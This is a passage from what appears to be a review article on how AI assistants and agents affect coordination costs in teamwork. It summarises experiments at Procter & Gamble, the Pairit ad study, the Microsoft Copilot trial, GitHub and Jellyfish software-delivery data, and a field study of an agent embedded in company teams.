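The researchers randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D employee, and most of the partners hardly knew each other. The pairs worked on a video call, where one partner shared a screen and submitted the result. All participants worked on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Each person working alone and each pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI or worked in a pair.

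| Arm | People | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations (standard error) | Average length in words | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 154 | – | 381 | 6% |
| Pair | 230 | 115 | +0.24 (0.12) | 412 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 155 | +0.37 (0.11) | 886 | 8% |
| Pair with AI | 252 | 126 | +0.39 (0.12) | 925 | 15% |

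The gains in quality are equivalent to about 6% for a pair without AI and 10% for either arm with AI. Every participant set aside a full working day, and the AI groups spent an hour of it learning to write prompts. The article's main text does not report how long each arm worked on its proposals. If all the arms took about the same time, a pair used about twice as many working hours per proposal as a single person.

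One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The person with AI did 0.13 standard deviations better, but this difference could be due to chance. Based on the article's standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.09 worse to 0.35 better. So the person with AI was probably not much worse than the pair, and the company needed half as many people.

The person with AI had less coordinating to do only because they worked alone. They didn't have to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar or explain what the customers wanted. A manager can't tell from this result whether AI would make coordination easier for two people who still have to work together.

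Comparing the two pair arms gives better evidence on that question. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI were also more likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, but that advantage is clear only when they are compared with individuals working without AI.

AI added 0.37 for people working alone and 0.15 for pairs. The researchers use these two gains to estimate how much of AI's benefit comes from replacing a colleague. They suggest that 0.15, or about 40% of the solo gain, comes from help with work that pairs also have to do, and that the other 60% comes from AI doing what a human partner would have done. They call this estimate indicative. Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 0.17, so it may be due to chance.

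If the gap is real, another possible cause is that two people sharing one screen have to agree on what to ask the AI and what to do with its answer, which may have used up some of the benefit. *The Cybernetic Teammate* notes that the tool was not built for groups. The researchers recorded every prompt and transcribed the pairs' conversations, which might show how much time the pairs spent reaching agreement, but the article's results are about the proposals and how people felt.

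The study's closest measure of the conversation between partners is how technical each proposal was. Without AI, pairs tended to submit either a clearly technical or a clearly commercial proposal, probably depending on which partner had more influence. With AI, more proposals fell in between. AI may have helped the two specialists combine what they knew, but it is equally possible that both accepted the AI's compromise. For many participants, more than three-quarters of the submitted text came from the AI.

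Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have moved some work to whoever read them next. People with AI were also worse at picking the best of their own five ideas, choosing it about 37% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs without AI. The ideas they chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. At Procter & Gamble, a good early idea goes on to further development, which the researchers could not observe, but the expert graders considered the AI-assisted proposals as feasible as the others.

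A pair working together for a day has few handoffs. By Brooks's count, two people have one link between them, and here both are looking at the same document. The workshop also removed the problem that the executives had complained about, because the researchers put partners in touch only once both had arrived, and anyone whose partner failed to turn up worked alone. In an ordinary week, the missing partner would have been the main coordination problem. *The Cybernetic Teammate* warns that one-day collaborations leave out longer coordination problems and repeated rework.

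### Replacing the partner with an AI agent

Another experiment, reported by Ju and Aral (2026) in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared pairs of people with pairs made up of one person and one AI agent. They built an online workspace called Pairit, where two partners can chat while they edit the same advertisement. In October 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly gave each person either a human partner or an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent received the chat, the text and a picture of the current image. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to act or wait. Like a human partner, it could send messages, edit text and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards which kind of partner they had.

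Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The final sample was 2,234 people, of whom 1,258 worked with an agent and 976 with another person. The teams made 11,024 ads in total.

People with an agent made 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs, or about 5.8 each compared with 3.9, based on the paper's totals. But a human pair together made about 7.7 ads in the 40 minutes, a third more than one person with an agent. A firm that wants the most ads per hour of each worker's time would choose the agents, while one that has both people free and needs as many ads as possible in a fixed time might not.

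The setup also made human partners coordinate more than they might have chosen to. They had to work on the same ad at the same time, and both had to confirm it before it was submitted, while a person working with an agent needed nobody's approval. Two colleagues in an office could have made separate ads, which would have been pooled work with almost nothing to agree on.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it's hard to say how much of the 50% came from the agent. Some of it may have come from not having to reach agreement, which would also have helped a person working without a partner. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they did not compare the teams with people working alone, and point to earlier studies in which AI made individuals faster.

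### More messages, fewer edits

Unlike the Procter & Gamble study, this one reports how the partners communicated. People paired with an agent sent 62% more messages than people paired with a human and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. The agent did 58% of the writing, whereas each partner's share in human pairs is necessarily 50% on average.

If each message counts as coordination, coordination increased, but a message to an agent often replaces the work itself. When one participant asked for an image of a professional-looking person at a desk, the agent supplied it. Typing the request was a form of informing and also most of the effort that went into the picture. Pairit logged the time of every keystroke and message, so researchers could in principle measure how long partners waited for each other, but the main results are counts and ratings.

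The share of messages about the task was also 25% higher with an agent, and the share of social and emotional messages was 18% lower. Ju and Aral conclude that agents reduce "social coordination costs". But there were 62% more messages overall with an agent, so people probably sent it about a third more social and emotional messages than others sent to a human partner, even though nearly 95% of them had worked out that it was an AI.

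Social messages may not be a waste of time. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages made more ads, while people who sent a larger share of task messages made fewer. Both associations almost disappear when a person is paired with an agent. The researchers didn't randomise how people talked, so perhaps teams that were already doing well had more time to be friendly.

### What changed between versions

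An earlier version of *Collaborating with AI Agents* reported 2,310 participants, 11,138 ads and a 63% rise in communication. The latest version, dated February 2026, reports 2,234 participants, 11,024 ads and a 62% rise. It excludes 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, in which one partner dropped out or ran out of time.

Ju and Aral exclude these sessions because they weren't really joint work. That makes sense for studying how partners collaborate, but the sessions are some of the most relevant data on what workers lose by depending on a partner, because anyone who shares work with a person risks that person being absent. The two versions differ by only 114 ads. If the missing people and ads all came from human pairs, putting them back would raise the advantage of working with an agent from 50% to roughly 57% per worker.

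### Whether the ads worked

Almost 2,000 other people were recruited through Prolific to rate the ads on seven-point scales, and 1,200 began the survey. They rated the text about a third of a point higher when a person had worked with an agent, and the images about an eighth of a point lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. The agent-assisted ads were also more similar to one another.

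Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X in January and February 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well once the analysis adjusted for their rated quality. A one-point higher image rating was associated with a cost per click about 29 cents lower, and better text was associated with slightly more clicks. Human pairs made better images and human-AI pairs wrote better text, so these advantages roughly offset each other.

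This is one of the few experiments that measure how the finished product performed with the public. Reassuringly, the extra ads per worker were not simply worse ads. But a real campaign needs somebody to choose among the ads, check the claims and keep the series consistent, and the researchers did not ask participants to do any of this. Having many similar ads might make choosing quicker, or might just be less useful.

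### Meetings that one person can't shorten

Both experiments created new pairs for a single session. Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot followed 7,137 people in their existing jobs for six months. It measured some coordination directly, because Microsoft's software recorded how long participants spent on email and in video meetings. Before the trial, they averaged 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in meetings.

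The 31% fall in email time applies only to regular users. The average fall across everyone offered the tool was 1.3 hours, or 11%. An earlier abstract by Dillon and colleagues reported a sample of 6,000 workers and a 25% fall among those who used the tool.

Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, and about as quickly. So the saving did not come from ignoring colleagues, although the researchers couldn't read the emails. Regular users also gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email.

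Regular Copilot users spent 11 minutes more per week in meetings, with a confidence interval from about 2 minutes less to 24 minutes more. The estimate is precise enough to make a large fall in meeting time unlikely for workers with Copilot compared with those without. People who were offered Copilot were slightly more likely to join late or leave early, which they could do without asking anyone.

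In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may have moved some work, such as brainstorming, into meetings. If so, there would be a benefit that the unchanged meeting hours don't show. But in their longer paper, Dillon and colleagues found no clear change in recurring meetings either, and they put more weight on the need for colleagues to agree on new habits.

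Giving Copilot to scattered individuals was a weak test of whether groups would change their meetings. In a team of eight with an hour-long meeting every Monday, one member with Copilot might get an automatic summary and happily skip the first half. The other seven couldn't, so the organiser would have no reason to change the meeting. Even if the team cut it to 30 minutes, a comparison between people with and without Copilot would miss the time saved, because all eight would save it. The trial would probably have found little change in meetings even if a full rollout would change them greatly. Randomising whole teams would solve both problems.

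The results by share of close colleagues with Copilot don't settle the matter. The table shows estimates for regular users.

| Outcome | Fewer colleagues with Copilot | More colleagues with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 3.4 hours less | 3.7 hours less |
| Meeting time per week | 19 minutes more | 4 minutes more |
| Time to finish a document with several authors | 32 hours less | 94 hours less |

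The difference for shared documents is large and consistent with Copilot helping more when co-authors also have it. But like the other two differences, it could be chance, and "more colleagues" often meant only one or two people.

The document figures also include waiting time, which few AI experiments record. They count all the hours from a document's creation to its completion, including nights and any days it spent waiting for comments. But they don't separate waiting from writing, so a document may have been ready sooner because colleagues replied faster or because its main author wrote faster.

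In firms where people used Copilot a lot, a larger share of its users used it in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that the meeting features may be more valuable when several people use them together. The firms chose their own training and management, so this pattern is only a correlation.

### Student teams over several weeks

Six months would be long enough for a team to change its habits, but few of the office teams had enough licences to try. *Out of sync*, a much smaller study by Nixon, Choi and colleagues (preprint, October 2026), gave every team an AI teammate and followed the teams for several weeks. The participants were 48 undergraduates on a course at a large American university, in 17 teams of about three. Once a week, each team discussed a problem by text chat for about ten minutes.

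The teammate, Alex Ivy, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It spoke unprompted, for example when the group agreed very quickly or a member fell silent, and the software limited it to about 30% of the turns. The researchers randomly assigned students to teams, and then teams to one of two versions of the agent. In nine teams, it challenged the group with "what if" questions. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and pointed out contributions others had overlooked, but it wasn't allowed to propose solutions.

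Every team had an agent, so the study compares the two versions but can't show whether either was better than having no agent. The researchers analysed four sessions. They excluded one because of a technical fault and another because its instructions were much longer.

Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But teams with the supportive agent rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start and higher by the end. The use of positive words in students' recorded reflections changed in a similar way. An experiment that ended after the first session would have favoured the challenging agent on both helpfulness and teamwork.

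Students found the agent more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, while their trust in AI before the course made no clear difference, so their ratings seem to have depended on what the agent had just done. This is a problem for one-off experiments, because a team's first impression of a tool may not predict much about how the team will work with it a month later.

The supportive agent may have slowly encouraged people to speak up, or the students may have bonded over having to put up with it. The teams that found their agent least helpful reported the most improvement in teamwork (a correlation of 0.64), which fits the second explanation. But with 17 teams, it's impossible to separate this pattern from the difference between the two agents.

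### How far 17 teams can reach

The study had 48 students, but the researchers randomised teams, so in effect they had 17 observations. To allow for this, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the labels "challenging" and "supportive" among the teams 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels produced a pattern as strong as the real one. For the crossover in teamwork, this happened in about 1.5% of the shuffles.

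This is a sensible test for a small study, but the estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small difference, to more than two, which is a very large one. The researchers also tested the pattern on the same data in which they had noticed it. They describe the tests as robustness checks and leave confirmation to a future preregistered study.

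The measure is also limited because it captures only how coordination felt. Students answered three questions about whether their team combined ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Nobody measured whether the teams solved the problems better, or how long they spent explaining, waiting or repairing mistakes. The study is good evidence that an experiment's length could change its conclusion, but weak evidence about what a supportive agent would do for a team of accountants.

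### How the four studies compare

| Study | People working together | Duration | Coordination measured | Coordination inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | One or two | One day | No hours or messages reported | From the quality and balance of the proposals |
| Ju and Aral | Two people, or one person and an agent | 40 minutes | Messages, edits and the division of writing | Time saved or lost by communicating |
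| Dillon and colleagues | Existing teams, with about seven close colleagues per worker | Six months | Email and meeting hours, and days to finish shared documents | Colleagues' reading time, and the effect of a whole team having the tool |
| Nixon and colleagues | About three students and an agent | Four analysed sessions of about ten minutes, over five weeks | Students' ratings of their teamwork | Hours, errors and the effect of having an agent at all |

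The student teams chatted for about 40 minutes in total over the four sessions, as long as one session on Pairit. But they also had time between sessions and a reason to keep getting along.

Team size may matter more than it appears to in the table. Two partners have only one working relationship between them, while a worker with seven close colleagues belongs to a group that has 28 if they all deal with one another. The two experiments with the clearest results on output both studied pairs, where coordination has the fewest ways to fail.

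The studies also found different effects on communication. Messages rose by 62% on Pairit, while regular Copilot users spent 31% less time on email. Both results can be true because many of the extra messages were instructions to an agent, while the email was mostly between colleagues.

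## Records that follow work from first draft to final output

The experiments at Procter & Gamble and on Pairit ended when people submitted a proposal or an advertisement. Software takes longer to finish, and platforms such as GitHub record nearly every step, including who changed the code, who reviewed the change and when a new version came out. Researchers can therefore compare AI's effect on a first draft with its effect on the finished product.

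A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. One or more commits go into a pull request. The developers periodically publish a numbered version for users, called a release.

### From a line of code to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages and studied three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. An interactive agent, such as Claude Code, edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An autonomous agent, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, takes a whole assignment and returns a pull request.

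The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, who had made a pull request on the corresponding date. They went back a year because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows how much more adopters produced than their matches 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to their own earlier output. The figures are rounded, so some sums are off by one.

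| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The paper's main result, that a 180% gain in commits shrinks to 50% in projects and 30% in releases, comes from these sums. The sums combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The 180% includes commits that autonomous agents wrote, while the 30% leaves out these agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

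The release figures also come from much smaller samples, which among agent users are only about 12% as large as those for commits. Demirer and colleagues dropped anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change needs a starting value. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect who was left in the sample. Results also differ by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but showed no clear change among users of the other two tools with separate estimates.

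All of these figures average each developer's percentage change, so they can be much higher than the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

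People may also adopt a tool just as they are getting busy, which would make any tool look useful. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, but rose about 23% after they started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%, and even 23% is well below the 109% for interactive agents.

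Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may have limited time to look for new ones.

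### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. For example, somebody has to check a pull request and decide what goes into a release. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

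[tAʳ + (1 − t)]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s.

The number t measures how heavily a stage depends on the material it receives. Starting from today's levels, 1% more material raises the stage's output by about t%. The number s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra material can make up for a lack of effort. If s is close to zero, extra material doesn't help, just as extra wheels don't help a bicycle factory that has run out of frames. If s is above 1, plenty of material can largely replace the effort.

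The researchers estimate s at about 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If, for illustration, t is 0.5 and AI triples the output of the earlier stage, then Aʳ is 1/27, or 0.037, and the sum in the brackets is 0.0185 + 0.5 = 0.5185. Raising this to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next stage produces 24% more. With unlimited material, Aʳ falls to zero and the result is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so the increase is only about two percentage points larger than with triple the material.

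Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches a later stage. In this example, a 200% gain at the first stage becomes a 24% gain at the next, so the pass-through is 12%. If s were 1 instead of 0.25, the next stage would produce 73% more rather than 24% more, and its gain would have no upper limit.

The researchers' own estimate of t is 0.75. They got both numbers from autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage has to come through the stages in between. The next table shows the results of applying the formula five times, starting from the 228% gain in lines of code.

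| Stage | Estimated from the records | Calculated with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

By the same formula, unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for the actual gain in code. A tool that helps at a later stage can raise releases much more. Doubling the number of pull requests, with no other change, would raise them by 25%, because the gain has only two more stages to pass through.

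Agents seem to help at later stages. The formula predicts a 9% rise in releases if interactive agents only write code, but the estimated rise is 20%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that agents also help developers by summarising changes and pointing out what a reviewer needs to know. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over more of the later work.

The close fit in the table is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They call the model highly stylised. It also keeps people's effort at each stage fixed, although a developer who saves three hours on writing could spend them on reviewing.

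The model's main limitation for measuring coordination is that it has a single term for all the human effort at a stage. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a developer who checks an agent's code alone from one who waits for a colleague's approval.

### Whole firms before and after adopting AI

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have data that can distinguish these two developers. The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms track their engineers' work. They include coding records from GitHub and similar platforms, staff lists, AI use, calendars, and task lists from programs such as Jira. A task in Jira is called an issue and counts as resolved once the code is in use.

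Firms adopted AI at different times, mostly because some needed longer for legal and security approval and small trials. Chen and Stratton use these differences in timing for a difference-in-differences comparison between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not yet done so.

The researchers have revised the paper twice this year in ways that affect the main result. Woodruff (2026) summarises the latest version, dated 14 November, in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table compares that version with the one dated 4 August.

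| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests after adopting agents | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues after adopting agents | No significant change | +14%, borderline |

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, and news reports from October still describe agents as producing more code but no more finished work. The November estimate of 13.7% is above that limit. The difference may come from five more months of data, collected while agents were improving, or from the change in the set of firms. The estimate is borderline, so the true effect could still be close to zero. If the estimate is right, a little over a third of the gain in pull requests reached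 finished work.

Firms might also have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide some of the gain. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used each issue's description to predict how long an engineer would need to complete it, and found no sign that issues had become larger.

Review became slower at the same time. According to Woodruff, the November version shows that the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56%. Pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 59% longer. Reviewers wrote 39% more comments on each change and, according to the August version, sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

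The extra review time probably includes waiting as well as work. With 36% more pull requests and 59% more time on each, total review time would more than double, but Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on reviewing rose by 43%. Much of the extra time may be spent waiting for the author to make changes or for the reviewer to return from something else. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 23%.

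Jellyfish also has calendar data, which could show whether these changes led to more meetings. The paper's abstract gives results for code, reviews, finished work and employment, but not for meetings. The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot is still the better evidence on meetings. Meeting time rose by 11 minutes a week in that trial, a small and uncertain increase.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment after firms adopted agents, and they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. So there is no clear evidence that the firms used the time saved on coding to do the same work with fewer people.

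### When a slow review is a coordination cost

It is useful to distinguish bottlenecks from coordination costs. A bottleneck is the stage whose limited capacity holds back the output of the whole process, while coordination costs arise only when people share work. People often use "bottleneck" for anything that slows down a project. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, for example, Imas counts waiting for code reviews, attending meetings and coordinating with teammates among the bottlenecks for a developer who writes code twice as fast.

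A person who works alone can have a bottleneck. Suppose a developer runs a small project by herself, her agent writes 20 changes a day, and she can check eight of them. The project gains eight changes a day, and a better agent won't raise that number unless its work is also easier to check. In the report on the bus service, the extra work of using agents included each colleague's review of her own agent's draft. She would have to do that review even if she had no colleagues, and a study that times her working day will count it.

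Waiting for a colleague's review is a coordination cost, because the wait would disappear if engineers could approve their own changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, retells an interview with a junior engineer from Chen and Stratton's paper. Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week. Even if an agent finished a change in ten minutes, the change could still wait several days for review.

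The same review can be both, and a longer wait is not proof that output has hit a limit. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a week. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval is

1/(10 − number of changes submitted per week) weeks.

With eight changes a week, approval takes half a week on average, and with nine it takes a whole week. All nine changes still get through, so the longer wait is a coordination cost that doesn't limit output. If developers submit twelve changes a week, the reviewer also becomes a bottleneck, because only ten can get through and the queue grows by two every week.

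Chen and Stratton's results probably show some of each. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, which is a coordination cost whether or not it reduced the amount of finished work. Finished work also rose by less than the number of pull requests, possibly because reviewers were too busy, the agents' code needed more repair, or some of that code was not worth finishing.

The two problems need different remedies. A developer who can't keep up with her own agent might use better automated tests or ask it for smaller changes. Neither would have helped the junior engineer much, but his team could have let a second person approve changes or divided the project so that fewer changes needed approval.

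Adding reviewers is hard because they have to know the code. In the November version, people who were already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews. Although 79% of the firms had adopted AI tools for code review, people still did most of the reviewing. Some of the waiting may be deliberate. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior colleague's approval for all such code.

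Chen and Stratton also use their model to project software output five years ahead. If reviewing stays as slow as it is now, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. These are simulations, and few forecasts about AI have held up for five years, but the gap between the two results gives some idea of how much output in the model depends on review speed.

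### One developer's tool and a whole firm's

Demirer and colleagues measure a tool's effect on the person who adopts it. If one developer's agent sends out 20 extra pull requests and a colleague spends two days reading them, the first developer's figures go up. The colleague's lost days don't appear in the study unless he is also in the sample as an adopter.

Unlike in a trial within a team, the comparison group here doesn't share this extra work, because a developer in 2024 did not have to review code from an agent released in 2025. But the study still adds up the gains for adopters and leaves out the losses for everyone else.

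A study that measures a whole firm counts both developers' work. In the earlier example with the office tool, where output was 100 + 15z − 10p, users produced 15 units more than their colleagues. If half of each team has the tool, average output is 102.5, so a study that compares whole firms would find a gain of 2.5 units instead of 15. That is the right figure for a firm where half the staff use the tool, but the gain from a full rollout is 5.

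This may be one reason Chen and Stratton find much smaller gains in code than Demirer and colleagues do. Another is that a firm counts as having adopted agents even if many of its developers rarely use them. The firms' developers also work mostly on commercial software, while Demirer and colleagues studied public projects. Without a study that measures both kinds of adoption in the same firms, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from spillovers between colleagues.

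Some of the work can also fall to people outside the firm. Companies often send changes to open-source projects that volunteers maintain, and the time volunteers spend reviewing those changes won't appear in the company's records.

### Firms and projects that review less

The firms in the Jellyfish data reviewed more slowly and wrote more comments, but other organisations have done the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The gain came ten months later, as individual developers used the tools more. A developer's rate of pull requests rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and eventually by about 50%.

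The number of pull requests per reviewer at this company roughly doubled. Automatic review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. The company may have been reviewing too much before, or problems may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company had made the number of merged pull requests its target, which reflected only the gain in speed.

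Public projects on GitHub show a similar pattern. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than people's and merged sooner. In projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes were merged unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of each type of change written by people. Developers seem to save their attention for changes that could do more damage.

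The study can't show that the agents caused this, because projects that use many agents may have had looser rules anyway. A project with a single owner also has no colleague to wait for. Still, the result means that longer queues are not inevitable. A team can choose to spend less time on coordination and accept a higher risk of repairs later.

These records are quickly going out of date. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The agent users studied by Demirer and colleagues had started using agents by the end of 2025, and reviewing agents' work has since become a much larger part of ordinary software development.

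### Less project management

Some evidence points to savings in coordination. Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied open-source developers when GitHub made Copilot free to the maintainers of its most popular projects. They compared maintainers just above the cutoff for free access with similar maintainers just below it. The developers with Copilot did more coding and less project management. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues read this as a sign that AI can reduce coordination overhead, because developers could do more on their own.

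However, project management that one person stops doing may also fall to somebody else or go undone. Records of each maintainer's own activity can't fully distinguish between these possibilities.

An earlier analysis of the Jellyfish data points weakly in the same direction. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used a language model and a smaller program to classify about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. They looked at tools such as Copilot and Cursor, before most firms had agents. After a firm adopted one of these tools, coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company rose by one percentage point, from 54% of its engineers' tasks. These tasks required collaboration less often than others, but a one-point shift can't have reduced collaboration much.

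These findings and the longer review queues don't necessarily contradict each other. Hoffmann and colleagues studied a tool that completes a developer's code, while the queues grew after firms adopted agents, which can write far more than their users could type. Chen and Stratton also found that the older tools had almost no effect on finished work. It is reasonable to expect coordination to fall when a tool helps one person think and to rise when it gives colleagues more work, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

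Agents may also change who coordinates the work. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of GitHub's autonomous agent. Developers who delegated work to it explored more new tasks without doing less of their usual work. They also moved into roles with more initiative and oversight in shared projects. A person in such a role typically has more people to keep informed, so less time coding could mean more time coordinating.

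### Danish payrolls

Software may be unusual because much of the work is easy to record and many developers use AI. In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and journalism, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used AI chatbots estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and recorded hours did not clearly change, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that any effects were smaller than 1%.

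A saving of 3% is far below the 40% in the best-known writing experiment, but the 40% applies to one suitable document and the 3% to a whole working week, in which people may write only a few. If somebody spends three hours of a 37-hour week on writing that suits a chatbot and does it in 40% less time, she saves 1.2 hours, or about 3% of the week, so this difference could account for the gap even if no time were lost to coordination.

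Payroll records cover all employees, including the colleagues who read the extra drafts. They could have shown an increase in coordination if it had required a lot of paid overtime, but they are much less useful for detecting coordination that fits within normal hours. An accountant who saves an hour on drafting still works 37 hours for the same pay, whether she spends that hour checking other people's longer drafts or working for an extra client.

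## Field observation, interviews and surveys of joint work

Payroll records can't show how people use the time that AI saves them, but researchers can ask people or watch them work. Interviews, surveys and observation are good for finding the steps by which a tool saves or takes up someone's time. One well-described case is enough to show that something can happen. Most of the studies below neither count cases nor compare against similar people without the tool, so they can't show how often it happens or whether AI caused it.

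### An AI agent with a colleague's access

The most detailed account is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months and produced over 11,000 responses. All the authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, and some built the agent. The researchers who interviewed its users had no part in designing it, and the developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotes.

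Team Agent, as the paper calls it, had its own account, and teams could give it the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. It mostly did coordination work. It scheduled meetings, filed bug reports, summarised discussions, searched for documents and kept track of projects. Anyone on the team could give it an assignment, but it also acted unprompted, for example by filing a bug report after people mentioned a fault in the chat. An administrator on each team chose which folders it could open by default, and people could add "#NoAgent" to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it.

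The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Many of the problems people described involved unwritten rules. In one chat, someone asked how a poster was coming along, and an AI agent shared a link to the unfinished draft, which its author had not wanted anyone to see yet. The agent had permission to open the file, but a human colleague would probably have known not to share it.

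On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president was senior to everyone working on the bugs but would not be fixing them, so the tags only gave a busy person more messages to sort through.

The agent also treated every file as current, so when it compared earlier and later versions of documents, it mistook the differences for errors and left comments about them. One participant recalled developers arriving in the morning to a pile of notifications and leaving their own work to deal with them. Coordination normally requires this kind of checking, but here the developers were checking errors that did not exist.

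Another participant said that when somebody asked for help in a group chat and the agent answered first, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even if the answer was useless. The person then had to wait longer for help, but a study of response times would have recorded a very fast reply.

Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't read. One thought his team might have been using its main chat less since the agent arrived, but the researchers did not measure this.

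The agent saved people time as well, and one participant called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that had got lost in the chat after a colleague posted it. The lead approved the document, which had been waiting for a month. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent suggested that two people who were posting most of the messages continue in a side thread, which spared everyone else their conversation. It also found a software fault in a way that one user thought no person would have tried.

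The agent's suggestions to meet could help one team and annoy another. One participant was glad when the agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting. Others found that it interrupted good discussions to propose meetings, and someone then had to decline a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted.

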